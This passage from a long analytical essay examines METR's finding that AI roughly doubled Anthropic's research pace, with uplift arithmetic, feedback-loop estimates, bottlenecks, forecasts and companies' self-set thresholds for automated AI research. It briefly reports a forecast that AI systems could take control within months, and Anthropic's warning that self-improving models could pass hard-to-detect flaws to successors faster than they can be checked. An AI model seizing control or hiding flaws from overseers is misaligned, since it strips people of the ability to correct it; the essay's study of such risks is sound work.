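In Epoch's figures, Anthropic's public models gained 22 points a year, while all leading companies together had been gaining 15.5. Measured against that rate, the acceleration is 1.4, not 1.7. METR also got 1.4 on the AECI when it included all developers. The exact match is partly luck, since the indices and periods differ, but both results may reflect the fact that Anthropic started behind and then caught up.

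Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for the fall from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress at that time, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its rivals' scores are misleading and its own trend is the better guide. If 1.4 is right, more than half of the apparent acceleration disappears, even before accounting for causes other than AI.

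### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI. "Guess" is METR's own word, and most of the reasoning is redacted. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on this point.

The percentage applies to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. The same sum gives quite different answers elsewhere in METR's range:

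| Overall acceleration | Pace without AI, if AI supplies 80% of the increase | AI's effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

The staff reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that is double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

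According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Such estimates can also be wrong, as in METR's own 2025 trial, where programmers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Staff who know that the new model is better may also give a bigger number, so the increase from one poll to the next could be misleading even if the same optimism affects both.

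The interviews were more informative about how AI helped than about how much it sped up the work. AI worked mostly as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although KSL reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR concluded that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This is a modest claim, because the same evidence would also be consistent with a much smaller speed-up.

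### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra has tested METR's conclusion another way, by working out how much AI would have to help researchers for it to be true. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her chain begins with the fact that AI speeds up only part of progress. If training compute keeps its old growth rate, better methods must supply the whole increase:

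m = 1 + (A − 1)/s

Here A is the acceleration of overall progress, s is the share of the old progress that came from better methods, and m is how many times faster the methods must now improve. For a doubling, A is 2, so m is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

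Cotra then calculates how much labour must increase to produce this algorithmic progress, using a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. In that case, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. A two- to threefold increase in algorithmic progress therefore requires AI to make the researchers 4 to 9 times as productive.

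The squaring depends on the equal weights. If labour has weight a, the required uplift is m raised to the power 1/a:

| Weight of labour | Uplift for methods 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's rule) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

An uplift of 3 to 5 is enough if people matter more than experiments, but if experiments matter more, the uplift needed is hard to believe and METR's result looks doubtful.

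Extra chips for experiments would also reduce the required uplift, because they would account for part of the speed-up. With equal weights, if Anthropic's experiment compute were twice what its old trend implied, the required uplift would be halved, from 4–9 to 2–4.5.

The required uplift also depends on the choice of function. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, slightly below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, it is about 4.5 to 12, close to Cotra's range. At 0.5, no finite increase in labour would double algorithmic progress. So if METR is right that AI caused most of a doubling, and experiment compute stayed near its trend, labour must be a better substitute for experiments than the most pessimistic estimates imply.

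Cotra then raises her estimate because the speed-up from a fixed uplift would fade. She suggests that after several months of faster progress, the uplift may need to be about 10 today, but warns that it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

An example shows why the uncertainty is so large. Suppose that before AI, effective research effort doubled every year, and that labour and compute have equal weights. To keep algorithmic progress at twice its old pace, the uplift must start at 4 and reach 5.7 after three months and 8 after six. To keep it at three times the old pace, the uplift must start at 9 and reach 18 after three months and 36 after six. Cotra's estimate of 10 is well within the three-month range (5.7 to 18) and near the bottom of the six-month range (8 to 36). If AI has been the main cause of a doubling in pace for more than six months, the required uplift soon exceeds anything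 even the staff report.

She remarks that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the staff's own answer of 12. This is weaker support than it seems, because her figure means that researchers do everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading, while staff answering quickly on Slack may have been thinking only of typical tasks.

The chain can also run in the other direction, from an estimate of uplift to the pace of progress. With equal weights for labour and compute, and with methods supplying half of the old progress, the pace just after the uplift arrives would be:

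| Source of the uplift | Uplift | Methods improve | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 |
| Staff answers for Mythos 5 | 6 | 2.4 times as fast | 1.7 |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.6 times as fast | 1.3 |
| Rush's correction of Kwa | 1.6 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.1 |

METR's figure of 2 is about right if staff can judge their own productivity. Kwa's estimate from code output implies that AI alone produced an acceleration of about 1.3 in the spring, at the bottom of METR's range. The models have improved since then, so the two estimates could both be right, but uplift would have had to rise about fourfold between the spring and October. Repeating Kwa's calculation with code figures for the autumn would be a useful check, and it would require only one figure from Anthropic, of a kind it has published before.

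### The critics and the replies

Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that sceptics raised two objections. They said that the published assessment lacks empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's progress seems to follow from its spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its capabilities. The sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind. Holtz, Krier and Ball all work for Anthropic's rivals, but were speaking for themselves.

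The objection about spending treats yearly growth in spending as comparable to METR's figure of 2, which measures a change in the rate of progress. A company's compute can triple every year while its models improve at a constant pace, and in that case its progress is not accelerating. Growth in compute could explain METR's result only if that growth had itself sped up. METR says it checked training compute and found that its growth had not sped up. The objection still applies to inference and experiment compute, and Ball's version of it is stronger than the general one.

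Ball does not deny that Anthropic is moving faster, but he counts this as weak recursion. METR's interviews support him, since they describe AI working as an assistant rather than as an independent researcher. If he is also right that the builders' capital limits such a process, the present speed-up would still be real but easier to stop, because investors or governments could cut off the money.

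The complaint about rigour is harder to answer. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and hand other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promised a further report with Anthropic's own analysis.

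His argument is reasonable for the details of training methods but weaker for the inputs that an outsider needs for growth accounting. Anthropic could publish headcount, training compute, experiment compute and inference compute as index numbers, with October 2025 set to 100, and a competitor would learn very little about how to train a better model. Readers could then see which inputs had started growing faster and how much of the speed-up was left to attribute to AI. The company also had financial reasons to be careful about what it disclosed, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

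Some of METR's defenders point out that the investigators changed their minds. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This is a fair reply to any suggestion that METR found what it wanted to find, but it doesn't show whether the investigators interpreted the evidence correctly. That question matters more, because METR itself said the evidence allowed several readings. Zvi suggests that Congress should ask for the full version. Someone with legal powers could examine it without publishing it, which would address McCandlish's concern about competitors and give METR's conclusion its first independent check.

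## How to judge whether the speed-up will compound

METR's finding, if it is right, describes the past year. Whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. A better model helps researchers get more done, and their extra research makes the next model better still. The speed-up compounds if this second gain is at least as large as the first. If it is smaller, each round adds less than the one before, and the pace settles at a new level.

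Rodriguez finds this frightening because each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe. But rounds could also get shorter while each one improves the model less than the last, so the size of the improvement matters too.

### The paths a gain can take

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a diagram of arrows. Each arrow's strength, called an elasticity, is the percentage by which the thing it points to grows when the thing it starts from grows by 1%. The strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its arrows, so arrows with strengths of 2 and 0.3 form a path with a strength of 0.6. When several paths lead back to the same starting point, their strengths add up. Growth accelerates by itself only if the total is above 1.

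The diagram contains three kinds of path:

- Existing methods affect the search for new ones. In farming, chip-making and other traditional industries, this path alone is far too weak to keep growth going.
- Better methods make models more capable, and the models help to find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core loop.
- More capable models earn more money, which buys chips and data for their successors.

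The core loop needs only the skills that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which models improve quickly at tasks that software can check, such as optimising code, while their value to the wider economy grows slowly. Someone who looked only at economic statistics could miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

### The break-even point

To find out how strong the core loop is, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers.

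The first is the return to research. They assume that methods become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, so the return is 1. The second is how much capability better methods bring. Models trained with twice the compute score about 4.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of methods does the same. In their equation this appears as 6.5, the gain when effective compute grows 2.72-fold. The third number is how much extra research effort one more index point brings. Nobody has measured it, so they ask how large it would have to be:

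1 × 6.5 × (extra research effort per point) > 1

The speed-up sustains itself if each one-point improvement in a model raises research effort by about 15%. The extra effort eventually makes methods 15% more efficient, which improves the model by another point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual return. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Sixteen successive 9% increases roughly quadruple output, so the return has been about 9% a point. To reach 15%, staff would have had to report a roughly ninefold gain. The researchers conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

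The 9% figure is generous in one way, because it is based on the staff's own estimate, without adjustment, and on the assumption that research effort grows as much as their productivity. If labour counts for half of research effort and experiments for the rest, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the effort, and the return falls to about 4%. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI went from barely useful to very useful, so the latest point may have brought a much larger gain than the first.

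The 15% is uncertain too. It depends on how fast methods have been improving, and the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list would move it a long way:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Break-even return per point | Index points a year this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 42% | 12 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% | 17 |
| 3.5 times | 14% | 18 |
| 10 times | 7% | 25 |

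At a tenfold yearly gain, the break-even point falls below 9%, and the loop would already sustain itself. As a check, the last column adds the growth in training compute, about 4.5-fold a year, and shows how fast the index should then have risen. The public index has risen by about 15.5 points a year since 2024, which fits a two- or threefold gain much better than a tenfold one. The check is rough, because outsiders have had poor estimates of training compute since 2024, but it supports Cunningham and colleagues' choice.

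They leave money out of this calculation because that path is slower, but it could still matter a great deal. The strengths of the paths add up, so if the core loop has 9/15, or 0.6, of the strength it needs, money has to supply only the other 0.4. By their equation, that would take about 6% more spending on compute for each index point. By Todd's count, the leading companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 10% for each point the index gained. But part of that growth came from customers discovering existing products, and Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, fund most of the companies' spending. A loop that relied on this path would also need ever more chips to accelerate, so it would not be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here.

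### Naam's estimate, and what METR's finding changes

Naam calculated in September that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By that estimate, it has 0.1 to 0.2 of the strength it needs, whereas Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at 0.6.

The choice of uplift estimate can account for most of a gap this size. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. Using the survey's figures in Cunningham and colleagues' equation gives a return of 2% to 4% per point, or 1% to 2% if labour is half of research effort. At these returns, the loop is 4 to 15 times too weak for the speed-up to compound, a range that includes Naam's estimate.

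Naam also cites OpenAI's own data, in which its agents succeeded without help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He extrapolates from Epoch's index that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours at 80% reliability, which is 16 times as long as the 15 minutes he finds in OpenAI's data. He believes a loop without people would need AI to string together many tasks that take weeks or months. That is a good argument against full autonomy in the near future. It is weaker evidence about how strong the loop is while people are still in it, because an assistant that needs correcting every hour can still save a lot of time.

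METR published its assessment after both estimates, and a short calculation shows how it bears on them. Take a loop with 0.6 of the strength it needs. If new chips add one point of capability, AI's extra help with research eventually adds 0.6 of a point, that gain adds another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points. A steady stream of gains from chips and hiring grows by the same factor. In general, a loop of strength k, where 1 is break-even, multiplies the pace by

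1 / (1 − k)

A loop at half strength therefore doubles the pace of progress, and the pace then stays constant. So METR's result doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining.

The formula can also be used to calculate the loop's strength from an estimated speed-up. METR's central estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.4. The low end of METR's range gives about 0.2 and the high end about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6 is slightly higher. Naam's range implies that AI would speed up progress by 11% to 25%. If METR's central estimate is right, the loop at Anthropic is at least twice as strong as he thought, but the low end of METR's range is consistent with his estimate.

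This reading assumes that AI's effect has had time to settle, and a year is hardly enough. If AI's help was still growing in October, the loop could be stronger than the pace suggests. METR thinks AI's contribution to the speed-up grew over time, according to The Indian Express. If the help instead came in one leap, as companies gave agents far more computation, the first year's pace could overstate the loop's strength.

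The staff polls give a hint about the latest returns, since the reported gain doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the new model is seven index points better (a little over three months of progress at twice Anthropic's old pace of 13 points a year), the doubling implies a return of 10% a point. If it is only four points better, the return is 17%, which is above break-even. Counting labour as half of research effort lowers the range to 5% to 9%. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so they can't show that the loop has passed break-even, but asking the same question about each new model would show whether it is getting closer.

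### What could slow the loop

A calculation with constant strengths doesn't account for what happens when something runs short. Economists and forecasters have named half a dozen things that could, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Experiment compute.** AI agents that do research run on the same chips as their experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share cannot grow another 100-fold unless it began below 0.01%. If some of this year's speed-up across the industry came from moving chips to agents, that part cannot be repeated. Each additional chip given to agents also leaves one fewer for experiments.

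Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better methods help mainly at large scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually have excellent methods for models it did not have enough chips to train. A more hopeful explanation is that companies found methods that suit large models because they expected to build large models, and would look for other kinds if chips ran short.

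**Chips, power and money.** The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute for individual models has grown faster, at 4.5-fold a year, and by the figures above it supplies more than half of progress. If that growth slowed to twofold a year, the index would rise about five points a year less, a loss of a third of its recent pace. AI's help with research would have to make up that loss before it could speed up overall progress.

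Local protests in the US have already led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects, all in the first three months of 2026. Cost is another constraint. According to the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, cited in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, every unit of progress has cost more than the last. This alone does not predict a slowdown, because the break-even calculation already assumes that each index point takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before. But it does mean that progress depends on investors who are willing to pay costs that keep multiplying.

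**Data.** The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. A company can make some of those gains only once, such as by filtering the junk out of its training text. But it can keep adding practice problems for reinforcement learning, because AI can help write them and software can grade many of them. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to slow progress on skills that software can't grade, which would produce the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

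**The length of training runs.** *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that recent economic models make runaway growth look too easy and neglect the time each round of improvement takes. Suppose that a new generation of models takes three months however clever the researchers are, and that the first generation doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. After a year, efficiency has grown 1,024-fold, and its growth is much faster than exponential. But efficiency never becomes infinite by any particular date, because only four generations fit into a year.

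Three months may be too long an estimate, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Companies can overlap their training runs or keep training an existing model. Long runs would therefore limit the later stages of an explosion more than they limit progress in 2027.

**Human judgement.** People still choose research directions, and AI agents did badly when Kirgis and colleagues gave them questions without a score. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* predicts that there will at first be limits on how fast a self-improving AI can improve, partly because building a model takes several kinds of specialist, some of whom are harder for AI to replace than others.

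The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this brake to disappear suddenly. He notes that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that an AI has now solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models excel at, where persistence uncovers many results that people had missed. The comparison works for the parts of research where a quick experiment gives a clear answer. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. It is much harder to check whether a research direction was worth a year's work, so AI's rapid progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon it will be able to choose worthwhile directions.

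Garicano and Imas estimated their own model of the loop and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Companies hope to compensate by running as many agents as their chips allow. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the results will disappoint them. In the experiments he reviews, many agents working in parallel get through a set of problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems rises steeply at first and then hardly at all. He admits that the data are thin. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a model in which agents find the easiest improvements first, so their early results look better than what follows.

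METR looked for such bottlenecks inside Anthropic and, according to Infobae, saw no evidence of major ones in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders cannot examine the reasoning because, as Zvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

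Zvi reads this finding as stronger than it is. He summarises it as saying that no bottlenecks would prevent progress from *accelerating* further, but as Infobae reports it, the finding is about whether progress can continue. It would still hold if a bottleneck kept Anthropic at its current doubled pace. METR does separately think the pace could accelerate further by default, according to the co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat. The finding also covers only 12 months, which is a short period for power stations and chip factories, because companies can usually see those limits coming years ahead.

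### How forecasters turn a speed-up into a date

Cotra subtitled her post on METR's report "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The reasoning is that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves. If researchers now do in a month what used to take a year, the same work will soon take them even less time.

The simplest calculation that gives her date assumes that every equal step in capability doubles the pace again. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the series ends at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's equations. On such a curve, the pace doubles whenever half of the remaining time has passed. If Anthropic's pace rose smoothly from 1 to 2 in the year to October 2026, there were two years left at the start of that year and one at the end. If it rose from 1 to A, the time left is 1/(A − 1) years:

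| Pace in October 2026, relative to a year earlier | Time left on the naive curve | End date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.3 years | early 2030 |
| 1.4 | 2.5 years | spring 2029 |
| 2 | 1 year | October 2027 |
| 3 | 6 months | April 2027 |

METR would not be surprised by any of these values for the pace, so its uncertainty alone moves the date by almost three years. The date depends just as much on how the pace rose. If 2 was the average pace over the year rather than the pace at the end of it, the same curve reaches infinity in January 2027. If the pace jumped to 2 at the beginning of the year and stayed there, the speed-up is not compounding and there is no such date. One year of scores is not enough to tell which of these happened.

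More scores will show whether the speed-up is compounding. If the old pace was 13 points a year on Epoch's index, Anthropic's best models would gain about 36 points between October 2026 and July 2027 on the curve that ends in October 2027, but about 20 at a steady doubled pace. Each score is uncertain by about three points, so that difference would be easy to see.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses more elaborate models. According to its November 2026 update, quoted in Zvi's newsletter, thezvi, all of its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. They describe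 research taste as the main remaining limit, so their date assumes that taste will improve about as quickly as other skills have.

The group says METR's report influenced it more than any other source. If METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks in November, which Zvi treats as another prominent reaction to the report. Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. His forecast assumes both that the loop compounds almost at once and that safety work fails to keep up, so evidence of rapid compounding is not enough to support it.

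The forecasts from Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Christiano are not independent. All three were responding to the same report, most of whose evidence is secret, and Cotra thanks two members of the AI Futures Project for comments on her post. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, all three forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He points out that with exponential growth, small differences in the rate of acceleration change the date a lot. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. His forecast is about autonomy, so it could come true even if AI development doesn't speed up.

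The September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, whose signatories include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more cautious about timing. Its scenario of a year's progress in a few weeks begins once AI can do expert-level research, but it gives no date for that. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports their estimate that a developer could then run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. They also say that an explosion is far from certain, and list limited compute, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it. If Naam's argument about parallel agents is right, most of those millions of AI workers would speed up work on easy problems but add little else.

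### The case for later dates

The best earlier forecast to compare with these comes from a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, before the faster trend began. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median chance of 20% to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8%. METR's finding of a doubled pace at one company falls short of that threshold, so the panel has not been proved wrong. But Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given only about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as they since have, and Greenblatt had also expected less. Because several well-informed people erred in the same direction within a year, the panel's older and lower forecast deserves less weight than it did.

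The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared at Anthropic by October either, though the predicted period does not end for another year.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, is sceptical in a different way. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argues that AI meets none of the definitions of that word he considers, including Good's. He writes that people can still switch the systems off and that employers who boasted of replacing staff are hiring again. He is right about the present, but no forecaster discussed here claims that Good's machine already exists, and a loop could begin to compound long before it produced one.

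Each of these positions depends on an assumption that events in 2027 could undermine:

| Position | Assumption that drives it | What would count against it in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | Each equal step in capability doubles the pace again | Anthropic gains nearer 20 index points than 36 by July |
| AI Futures Project | METR is right, and research taste improves as fast as other skills | Experts still reject AI-led papers on open questions late in the year |
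| Christiano | The loop compounds within months, and safety work falls behind | People still direct research and can retrain or stop the models in November |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | Returns to research stay high after full automation | AI takes over most research tasks, but efficiency doubles no faster |
| Clark | AI learns to handle every stage of building a model | Agents still need frequent rescue on tasks that take a few days |
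| The 2025 panel | AI's help offsets rising difficulty but does little more | Several companies' models improve at three times the old pace |
| Naam | Diminishing returns weaken every part of the loop | Unaided agents reliably finish day-long research tasks at OpenAI, and the public index steepens |
| Garicano and Imas | Ideas get harder to find faster than AI can help | The cost of each further index point stops rising |

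A slow year would not refute the early forecasts if the companies had chosen to slow down. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Observers could still learn whether the loop was getting stronger by measuring the return on each index point, which does not depend on how quickly the index rises. As an inexpensive first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, and repeat the questions each time a better model comes into use.

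## How to read the thresholds that companies set for themselves

Forecasters can wait until 2027 to see who is right, but AI companies have to decide sooner. The leading companies have promised to take extra precautions once AI speeds up their research enough or takes over enough of it. Each company defines "enough" for itself and judges whether its own models have reached that point. It has better data for this than anyone else, but also more to gain or lose from the answer.

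### What the definitions require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic can cross its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic recognises by three conditions:

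- It observes, or expects, capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect, and also at twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
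- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

Anthropic illustrates "double" with a hypothetical normal year in which training compute triples and better methods triple what each unit of compute achieves, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it used to grow in two. At 1.9 times the old rate, METR's figure for Anthropic's own index, it would grow about 65-fold.

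The company also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and that methods supply half of all progress. Under those assumptions, researchers who are twice as productive improve methods only 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress is 1.2 times as fast.

OpenAI set two levels of AI self-improvement in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of this, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months of progress fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress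 took in 2024. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework in August, so these definitions may have changed since.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a level for acceleration and a level for automation. The company would reach the acceleration level when its use of AI made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It would reach the automation level when AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, for about the same total cost.

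| Threshold | What it tests | Amount required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Whether AI could build its successor without human researchers | All research staff |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Whether progress is faster, AI is a substantial cause, and the speed-up is likely to grow | 2 times the old pace |
| OpenAI, High | Whether researchers use AI and get a lot of help from it | One good assistant each |
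| OpenAI, Critical | Whether AI could build its successor alone, or has made progress much faster | 5 times the 2024 pace |
| DeepMind, acceleration | Whether progress is faster because of AI | "Substantially", with no number |
| DeepMind, automation | Whether AI could do a research team's work alone | Any one team |

Two companies in the same position could therefore make opposite announcements. If AI doubled a laboratory's pace while people still chose the research, the laboratory could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's Critical level. Another laboratory, whose staff had excellent AI assistants but whose progress was only 20% faster, could reach OpenAI's High level and fall far short of Anthropic's threshold.

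Only Anthropic's thresholds cover a speed-up that feeds itself, and they require only a judgement that more acceleration is likely. No company requires a measurement of how strong that feedback is. The automation thresholds also concern what AI could do, rather than what it is doing. A company whose models could replace its researchers would have crossed the threshold even if it kept those researchers and they still helped build the next model.

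### How Anthropic changed its definition

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration in progress. It has since removed the lower level. The current threshold is met if AI can replace the whole research staff or if progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

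Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised the research threshold in April and again in July. The July revision deals with a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, and progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI makes up the difference. AI has then doubled the speed of research compared with a world without it, but the models' scores would improve no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold.

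The reason it gives is sound. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which may never happen if research keeps getting harder fast enough to cancel out AI's help. But the threshold would miss other risks in that situation. The company would owe half its progress to AI, and its staff might no longer be able to follow the research in detail.

The revision made the threshold harder to cross, five weeks before Anthropic published a report that had to apply it. This timing does not show that Anthropic changed the rule to suit the result. But a reader who sees "not crossed" in two documents has to check whether both used the same version of the threshold. Anthropic concedes in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

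### From "not yet" to "may imminently"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. It covers the company's models up to 15 July, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that it was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best tests had saturated. Anthropic also said in the report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

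Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the factor as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's central estimates for October imply that Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. By those estimates, "not yet by a factor of 2" would have been literally true in October, even though the pace had doubled.

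METR still had good reason to say that the public report understated the acceleration, because Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was some way short of 2. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic published its next figures in the system cards for new models. According to Zvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure was 1.9. Together, these figures don't show that the pace rose from month to month. The 1.5 is a minimum, so it is compatible with either of the others, and METR's 1.9 differs from the 1.7 because of which models METR included.

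In October Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public. It told investors that with recursive self-improvement, models could pass on to their successors flaws that would be hard to detect or repair, and new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and put safeguards in place (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Cotra reports that in the first week of November the company added to its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

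Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She argues that METR found a doubling and attributed most of it to AI, and that these are the main things Anthropic's definition requires. The words "observe or expect" in the definition also support her case, because they mean Anthropic could cross the threshold before it had a full year of data at the new pace.

The definition makes this less certain, however. Anthropic's rule requires a comparison with the fastest extended period, but METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Using the fastest period cannot make the ratio larger and may well make it smaller. If Anthropic's fastest run of three generations before AI's help mattered was 20% faster than its average, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR itself suspected that the earlier period had been unusually slow.

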